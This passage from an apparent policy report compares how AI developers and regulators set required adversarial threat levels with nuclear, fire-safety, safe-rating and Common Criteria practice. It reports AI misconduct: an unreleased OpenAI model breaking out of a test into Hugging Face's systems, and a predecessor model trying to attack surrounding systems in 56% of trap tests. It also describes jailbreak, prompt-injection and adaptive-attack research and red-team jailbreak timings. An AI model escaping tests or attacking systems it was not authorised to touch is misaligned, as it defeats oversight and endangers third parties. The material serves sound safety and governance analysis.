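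The plant passes in all three cases, but how well the people living nearby are protected depends on why the regulator chose six attackers. If the analysts are right that at most six would come, the requirement covers the threat. If the regulator has left larger groups to the police, the neighbours are safe only if the police can stop those groups. If the regulator chose six because the plant could pass at that number, there may be nobody preparing for a group of seven to 12, and people couldn't tell this from the official requirement.

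The most useful evidence that an estimate was lowered is a dated assessment that the analysts finished before they heard from the industry. An auditor can compare it with the final version and ask what the analysts learned in between. If they received no new intelligence, they should be able to point to a mistake in their first assessment. The auditor can also check whether the analysts applied the same reasoning elsewhere. The NRC's staff, for example, left some weapons out for power plants but kept them for sites with weapons material. Better still, a second group of analysts could study the same intelligence without knowing what any defence would cost.

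If a requirement is lowered because part of the threat is someone else's job, the original estimate should stay on file next to the lower requirement, with a written reason for the difference. Someone else must also have accepted responsibility for the remaining threat and be able to deal with it. Brian argued that nobody had done so for the weapons the NRC rejected. She expected an attack to be over in three to eight minutes, while DOE's timelines suggested that a police assault team would need an hour and a half to two hours to arrive and engage. If those figures are right, the police would arrive too late to stop a heavily armed attack unless they kept a team nearby.

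On this evidence, the NRC did better with aircraft than with the two weapons. It had publicly named the agencies responsible for aircraft, but Brian could find nobody who had taken over the job for the weapons. She thought the government should step in, at the industry's expense, when private guards aren't enough. This would also weaken the industry's incentive to ask for an easier threat, because the industry would pay for the protection either way.

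The order of events matters most in judging whether a test was fitted to the result. An auditor needs to know when the scenario was fixed, when the system was first tested against it, and which scenarios were dropped in between. In 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not yet run mock attacks based on the new threat, so its staff had no actual test results. But the Nuclear Energy Institute had told them that some sites lacked the land to withstand the larger bomb and that one weapon would defeat the plants' shielding, so they had a good idea of what would fail. It was legitimate to ask about this, because a regulator can't decide what guards can reasonably be expected to do without knowing what they are able to do. The mistake was to give the answers to the people who were still estimating what attackers might bring.

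If a building passes its design fire by only a few seconds, that is weak evidence by itself that the engineer chose the fire because the building could pass it. An honest engineer may also end up with a narrow margin, because extra doors cost money and a sensible client stops adding them once the building passes. It is stronger evidence if engineers assume milder fires for similar storerooms in buildings with fewer exits, since the number of exits shouldn't affect how fast the contents burn at first. An approving authority could also ask for every fire the engineer considered, with dates, and rerun the rejected ones on the final design. If the design fails only the fires rejected after the first calculation, the engineer should have to justify each rejection without mentioning the design.

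## Which adversarial scenarios must AI developers pass today, and who chooses them?

Rules in Europe and the United States mostly require AI developers to write down which dangers they have considered and how they guard against them. The developers choose the attackers, the tests and usually the pass criterion. They face nothing comparable to the NRC's rule for nuclear power plants, which describes an attacker that every plant must withstand.

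### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

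The Code's safety and security chapter names four dangers that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the developer must write risk scenarios, which describe how its model could lead to the harm. The developer decides how many scenarios to write, how detailed to make them, and how much risk is acceptable. If the risk exceeds that level, the developer must reduce it before going any further, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch policy group.

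The Code comes closest to setting a threat level in its rules on the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The developer must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it will protect the weights from, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the required protections against insiders. The developer must check the background of people who can reach unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out, and look for signs of tampering in the training data.

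A signatory therefore can't ignore insiders, but it can choose how capable an insider to assume. Two companies could both name insiders in their goals, while one plans for a junior employee with a memory stick and the other for a senior engineer working with a foreign intelligence service.

The Code is firmer on outside testing. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code also requires regular security reviews by outsiders.

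California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as an incident in which an AI model's actions, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework, their own rules on which dangers they test for and what protection each requires. The framework has to explain how the developer protects its model weights from insiders and outsiders and how it uses outside testers, but the law sets no minimum for either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

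New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both states define how much harm is too much, but they set no threat level and leave the developer to say who might cause that harm and how.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. If a developer promises to withstand 40 hours of expert red teaming and the red team succeeds in 30, it has clearly broken its promise. Promising only "appropriate" safeguards is much less risky for the developer because a violation is harder to prove.

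The largest developers have also separated the documents they write to comply with the law from their voluntary ones. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, as the foundation. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework. A regulator would presumably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

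The developers had a large part in designing this system. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules.

### What the developers require of themselves

Anthropic's framework says the most about attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since July. It links four levels of AI capability to the attackers that a developer should be able to resist:

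- If a model can help make known chemical or biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and fairly small teams with basic technical training. They may misuse the product or steal the weights, though the precautions against theft cover only opportunists.
- If a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the attackers are well-funded teams, for example with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs.
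- If an AI system has wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly, the attacker is the AI system itself.
- If AI can automate research on a large scale, the attackers include users backed by the most powerful states, and malicious employees up to and including the company's own chief executive.

This list is more demanding than any regulator's, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. A separate column lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and it specifies weaker attackers or none. For new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. The company itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" ones to more kinds of use. It designed the ASL-3 protections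 in 2025 for sophisticated non-state attackers.

The difference is largest for automated research. A company that followed the recommendation would need controls that its chief executive couldn't bypass. Anthropic itself plans to log all its critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and fund ambitious research on security. These measures could be very useful, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still be unable to stop the attacker it describes.

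Anthropic accepts stricter duties in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will either delay or match their overall protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement into two levels, High and Critical. Its safeguards against misuse are meant to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and restrict risky capabilities to vetted users. The framework is less clear about model theft. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic asked OpenAI to say which attackers it does and doesn't plan to withstand, as Anthropic had done.

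The table compares these two frameworks with Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe them.

| | Attackers it names | Excluded or left open | What counts as enough | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Small teams up to major states, insiders, AI systems | No guarantee against the strongest | A strong argument that attackers won't become much more dangerous | Chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, board approves |
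| OpenAI | Malicious users, the model itself | Which thieves its security must stop | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Company leadership, but a board committee can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Thieves, by reference to a published security scale | What "severe harm" means | A reasoned case that the risk is acceptable | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
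| Meta | Attackers in a written scenario for each catastrophe | Attacks that are already possible without the model | Risk reduced to "moderate" | A leadership team |

None of the four sets a numerical threshold that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a number of hours or a jailbreak success rate.

All four also allow the company to consider what other models or competitors do. Meta's strictest rules apply only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Google DeepMind can take into account how little risk it adds compared with competitors. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would stay more protective than the competitor.

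There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one chatbot, a second company achieves little by refusing to provide it. But the clauses can also lower everybody's standards step by step. Suppose three companies each require their safeguards to withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and a fourth releases a similar model that withstands ten. The first company lowers its requirement to 20 hours, which is still twice as good as the newcomer. The other two now have a second competitor below 40 and can make the same argument. Nobody has discovered that attackers are weaker than they thought. (These numbers are invented, since no company publishes such a requirement.)

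### How specific are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve company frameworks published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process, with the four parts weighted equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

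Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not using answers that others had already written. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been replaced.

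Meta scored highest, at 41%, on modelling how harm could happen, which is the closest thing to writing scenarios. xAI came second with 31%. Meta describes, for example, a fully automated attack on a company network that has every software update and follows best security practice. The attack must cost much less than hiring criminals to do it, or take little time. xAI divides making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies chose the most important ones.

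Companies did even worse on looking for dangers that aren't on their lists. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and the rest scored at most 10%. Fire engineers, by contrast, list possible fires before choosing among them. OpenAI once had something similar in the first version of its framework, a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk.

The largest gap in required scenarios is the pass criterion. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Meta's scenarios were among the best, but it scored only 10% even for describing a threshold in words.

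The scores measure what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with far too lenient thresholds, or badly despite good internal practices. The criteria are also deliberately ambitious, and another group of graders would weight them differently. AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The ranking is therefore less informative than the gaps all the companies share.

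### Can government testers stop a release?

Government teams at Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test leading models, often before release. Both test whether models could help with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons. AISI also tries to break the models' safeguards and studies whether a model could escape human control.

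Neither government set up its team as a licensing authority. Developers agree to give the testers access, and the testers report their findings to the developers. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and companies kept releasing models. The tests probably made those models safer, because a developer can fix a weakness it knows about. But a developer can still release a model that fails the tests, so passing them isn't a requirement.

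A government that wants to stop a release needs a separate legal power. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5, after a dispute about a jailbreak that no published rule had required Anthropic to prevent. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under powers that were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission would have to base such an order on the Act's general duties, because the Code doesn't specify any attack that every model must withstand.

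OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. The proposal would give governments a bigger role, but it doesn't settle whether a failed test should block a release.

### Anthropic's rule on insiders

Critics have accused several AI companies of changing their requirements to fit what they could meet. The best-known case concerns a footnote.

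Anthropic had promised ASL-3 security for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from this standard, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, excluded two broader groups, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. After this change, ASL-3 security was no longer supposed to stop a skilled employee who planned to steal the model's weights alone, without help from any government.

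Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was the company's first model with ASL-3 protections.

One critic wrote the next day that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the critic doubted this because the new exclusion seemed to apply to any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees had such access or which systems it meant.

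Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. ASL-3 was mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons from an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and the few employees who might be capable of theft didn't change the risk much. The other danger that called for ASL-3 was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

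The first reason is weaker than it looks. An employee who steals the weights can publish them, and then large numbers of people do have an unguarded model. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but it can't take back published weights. The number of employees also matters a great deal. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* employees does so is

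1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*

That is about 1% a year for 100 employees and nearly 10% for 1,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the critic wanted to know how many people had access.

Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks were the greater danger at the time. Its published plans for ASL-3 also kept some protections against employees, including limited access to the weights, approval by several people and monitoring. A skilled engineer who needs that access for work is much harder to stop than a curious colleague.

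The previous section distinguished between lowering an estimate of the threat, leaving part of the threat to others, and fitting a test to a known result. Officially, Anthropic lowered its estimate, arguing that skilled insiders added little risk. But the timing suggests that it fitted the test to a known result. Anthropic cited no new evidence about insiders, and the dangerous capabilities that required ASL-3 were the same as in March. However, nobody outside the company has shown that its security would have failed the old standard. An internal assessment dated before May 14 could settle this. If it found that Anthropic couldn't stop skilled insiders, the company would find it hard to deny that it changed the standard in order to pass.

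A second accusation came the same week, when *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before it released a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic had removed the promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so the rule added needless complexity. That may be true, but the promise had also required the company to write its next requirement before it had a model that would have to meet it.

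The timing is even more awkward for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also found that the final version no longer promised outside testing of safeguards and often replaced "would" with "may". A draft isn't a binding promise, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds measured the wrong thing, but it published no explanation like Anthropic's.

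### Changes in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. In the policy, Anthropic says it dropped the promise because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused and others didn't. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely.

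This resembles the NRC's decision to leave aircraft attacks to the military, since Anthropic still describes the stronger attackers and says that defending against them takes more than one company. But the NRC could name the agencies responsible, while nobody has accepted responsibility for the attackers Anthropic can't promise to stop. Anthropic hopes for regulation and for similar efforts by its competitors.

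The rewrite also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The old policy required extra steps once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that this was getting harder to conclude with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

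Doubling the rate of progress is a high bar because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective. In July the company clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. For example, if the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them, the model hasn't crossed the threshold, even though the tools have doubled the rate of progress (3 × 3 = 9).

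So a threshold that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out gave way to one that is much harder to reach. What the old threshold required is a different matter. Its main demand was a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had started to publish such analyses before the rewrite, and now has to publish a report on these risks every three to six months whether or not a model crosses the threshold. The change therefore removed less protection than it might seem to. One thing that does depend on the new threshold is outside review, which becomes compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed it and leaves out important information. (The trust that oversees Anthropic's mission can also ask for a review.)

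OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra before it had fully written the security requirements for models at that level. Its framework requires development to halt when a model reaches Critical, but describes the necessary security in detail only for High models. In August 2026 the company said that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It also said that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

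OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the Astra model was Critical. According to the post, its safeguards had to stop malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on such targets. They also had to stop Astra itself from taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI concluded in the same post that the safeguards were good enough, and it released the model two days later.

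OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The predecessor tried to in 56% of those tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the post gives no minimum that Astra had to reach. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times against a 91.5% refusal rate would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one request through. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and monitoring behind the model's refusals, so the true risk should be lower. But a refusal rate can't serve as a pass criterion unless someone also states how many attempts the attacker gets.

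OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the highest level, Critical, when it could have argued otherwise. It also paused some training for two weeks and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities, so it would be unfair to say that it lowered its standard. The problem is that OpenAI decided what a Critical model must withstand, tested the model and judged the result within a few weeks, with a product waiting for release. At the end of September it was still working on a framework for its training safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

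A company can set a criterion well before it knows the result. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated red team with bounties on its biological weapons filters. This tested the red team, not a model. Anthropic judged the result itself, but anyone can compare the February wording with the October result.

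## How can a test specify an attacker's strength instead of a list of attacks?

A regulator that wants a firmer standard than "appropriate" safeguards could publish a list of attacks and require every model to withstand them. Compliance would be easy to check, and the list would be the same for every company, like the eight fire scenarios in NFPA 101. But an attacker can read the list, or guess what is on it, and try something else.

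### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes for 12 published defences for language models. Some defend against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text, such as an email, that an AI system reads for its user. The inventors had mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Most had reported that almost no attacks got through.

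Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attackers, which study a defence and change the attack to suit it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% against the one that held up best. Two defences that change how the model's instructions are laid out had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed, standard list, but let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a third, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. If passing had required that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, all three would have passed with the fixed list and failed with the adaptive attackers.

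An automated attacker beat one defence 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in only 69% of a selected subset of the scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on its own, while a leading AI company combines several and watches for suspicious accounts. Newer work suggests combining defences doesn't solve the problem. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, New York Times reporters watched AISI's red team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it answered a request about a biological weapon that it had at first refused (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

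Adaptive attackers don't always succeed. In FAR.AI's test two months later, two leading models withstood every attack within the budget. A test is more useful if it measures how much effort an attack takes, which a list of attacks can't do.

### Realistic limits on the attacker

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left that question aside and gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Assuming such a strong attacker is normal in cryptography, where a good code should withstand any computer that anyone could build. It is less helpful for a required scenario. If nearly every chatbot fails against an attacker with unlimited resources, the test can't distinguish one that takes ten minutes to jailbreak from one that takes a month.

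Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about image recognition. They were studying adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make an AI system misclassify them, and set rules for what the imagined attacker could do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security must give at least one convincing example of a situation the rules fit. The example could be rough and could involve a future threat, but they wanted researchers to favour real systems that somebody plausibly wants to attack.

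The two arguments are compatible. A test can limit what the attacker has, for the reason Gilmer and colleagues give, and still let the attacker use it however they choose, as Nasr and colleagues' results suggest it should. People who test safes have long worked in roughly this way.

### Minutes and tools

The American testing organisation UL (2009) sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15 and TXTL-60X6. The letters give the means of attack (TL for tools, TR for torches, TX for explosives), and the number gives how many minutes of attack the safe must withstand. "X6" means the testers may attack the body of the safe as well as the door.

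To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe must withstand two skilled testers for 15 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, which is too small for most people's hands. The testers choose where and how to attack, but can use only tools from a permitted list. A TL-30 test gives them 30 minutes and adds power saws and cutting wheels to the list.

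Two details make the test harder on a safe than the rated time suggests. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, so a burglar who stops to change drill bits would need longer than the rating suggests. The testers also have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. The rating therefore measures how long a well-prepared attack takes to carry out, excluding the time needed to devise it.

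The US government also varies the required time with the attacker's aim. According to NAVFAC, the Navy's engineering centre, Class 5 government filing cabinets must resist 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace that even an inspector would find. A spy would need this kind of entry to copy documents without anybody knowing. The cabinets must also resist 30 man-minutes of covert entry, which leaves traces only an inspector would notice, and 10 man-minutes of forced entry, which a thief who doesn't care about damage could use. Class 6 cabinets have no forced-entry requirement, so they suit places where guards would hear a drill.

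A similar distinction would be useful for chatbots, because a safeguard could be weak against someone who needs one harmful answer and strong against someone who needs help for several weeks. The first person may not mind if the developer bans the account a minute later, but the second has to avoid detection the whole time.

### A points score for attacks

Safe ratings work because the tools are few and familiar. Testers of computer products face more kinds of attack, and many of them use a points system from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. The method in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) scores each attack on five factors:

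| Factor | Points (selected values for time) |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

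The evaluator lists possible attacks, works out their scores and tests them where necessary. Only successful attacks count, and the easiest one decides the result. If the successful attacks have scores *S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃ and so on, the product passes when

min(*S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃, …) ≥ *L*

*L* is 10 if the product must resist a "Basic" attacker, 14 for "Enhanced-Basic", 20 for "Moderate" and 25 for "High". The evaluator may not exclude an attack because of its method.

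The standard gives an example in which people log in at a terminal with a code of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 are forbidden. In the worst case the user picks a four-digit code. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 of these without repeated digits, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can try five codes every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

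That is more than a day and less than a week, so the attack gets 1 point for time. It gets none for anything else, because a layman can do it without special knowledge or equipment and nobody controls access to the terminals. With a total of 1, the system fails at every level. Requiring six digits would raise the average guessing time to about 52 days, which is worth 7 points, still short of the required 10.

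This table wasn't designed for chatbots, but it can be used to score AISI's results. The jailbreak that took an expert just over seven hours scores 6, all for expertise. The attacker needs only public information, an ordinary account and a computer, which add no points. The fortyfold increase from ten minutes to seven hours adds none either, because both times are under a day. Safeguards that score 6 would fail even against a Basic attacker. To reach 10, they would have to hold out against the same expert for more than two weeks, and to reach 25, for more than six months.

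The verdict also depends on how the evaluator classifies the expert's software. The standard counts extensive attack programs as specialised equipment, worth 4 points. If the software qualified, the total would be 10 and the chatbot would pass at the lowest level. Common Criteria says that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together.

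Still, the table makes evaluators consider factors that hours alone leave out, such as opportunity. If a company changes a secret key every week and an attack on it takes two weeks, the attack gets no score because it can't succeed. Similarly, a jailbreak that takes a novice two weeks to use is harmless if the developer reliably finds and blocks it within one week, at least until somebody finds another jailbreak.

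### RAND's five classes of attacker

The attacks discussed so far go through the product. A thief who wants to copy a model's weights has many more ways in, including bribery, burglary and flaws in suppliers' software. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), sorts such operations into five classes by the attackers' resources. The definitions below come from that report, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted them unchanged this July.

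| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
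| 4. Standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades |

Five matching security levels describe what it would take to stop each class of attacker. To write them, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attacks that could steal a model's weights. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then generally assigned each protective measure to the level matching the lowest class that scored above 1 on the attack the measure guards against. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for classes 1 to 3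 but feasible for class 4 or 5, so the measures against them appear only at the top levels.

The experts mostly agreed about the weaker classes of attacker and disagreed much more about the two strongest, as one would expect given that states keep their best methods secret. RAND's researchers think this secrecy may also have led them to underestimate the threat.

RAND also warns against rating security by what one attack would cost. Suppose an unknown flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal who uses it once pays the full price, but a state that uses it against 20 targets pays $25,000 per target. A company that is too expensive for the criminal to attack may therefore still be cheap enough for the state.

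Ranking all attackers on one scale is a big simplification, as RAND acknowledges. Class 3, for example, groups disgruntled employees with ten-person hacking teams because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company well protected against the hackers but badly protected against its own engineers would have no clear place on the scale. This matters when a developer excludes some insiders from its security promises, as Anthropic did in 2025.

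Another difficulty is that the levels replace a description of the attacker with a list of defences. An auditor can check whether a company has the measures for level 3. To find out whether those measures would stop ten professionals with a million dollars, someone would have to hire such a team, which is expensive but possible. No company can hire 1,000 people for several years to find out whether it has reached level 5. Required scenarios for the strongest attackers will therefore have to rest largely on expert judgement and on tests of individual defences.

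### What has changed since 2024

The 2026 report extends the scale from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Someone can steal these by overhearing a conversation or glancing at a screen, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack methods, including risks from former employees, bringing the total to 44. Experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some of them, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

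Weights and insights now have separate levels, and a company might reasonably aim for level 4 with its weights and level 2 with its insights. The report describes the protection needed against each class of attacker. A regulator could use these classes as ready-made threat levels, but would still have to decide which class a company should have to withstand, because the report doesn't.

Detailed rules for level 5 have begun to appear. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, starts with measures that a company must plan years in advance, such as special buildings and hardware. Later versions will add most of the other measures needed for level 5. Even the finished standard would provide only security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest states.

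### How long it takes to break a chatbot

The closest thing that AI safeguards have to a safe rating is the time an AISI expert needs to find a strong universal jailbreak. By "strong" AISI means that it gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. According to Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, this is "a pretty rough metric", and the team is working on better ones. The published figures vary widely:

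| What the red team attacked | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A single model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, hacking | About 6 hours |

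The first five rows date from 2025 or earlier. The last comes from The New York Times, which doesn't say whether the jailbreak met the same standard as the others or how many people worked on it. If four people worked for six hours, the total would be 24 person-hours. Safe cabinet ratings avoid this ambiguity by using man-hours.

A single number for a whole model would hide how much its resistance varies by type of harm. If a required scenario gave the attacker an hour, the model in the table's third row would pass for biology and fail for other harms. AISI also found that general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so a regulator can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

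These times are also probably out of date for the best-defended models. In June, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But an unsuccessful search gives only a lower limit on the time needed to find one.

### Whose hours?

An hour of work by AISI's red team isn't equivalent to an hour of work by other attackers. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it gives no figure. Clymer and colleagues' method requires that figure because its attacker is a novice.

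The testers also improve. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the red team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the team had become twice as fast during the six months between the two models in the first rows, the safeguards would really have improved eightyfold, and the next generation of testers might still defeat them in half the time. A red team could check for this by occasionally retesting an old model with its new methods.

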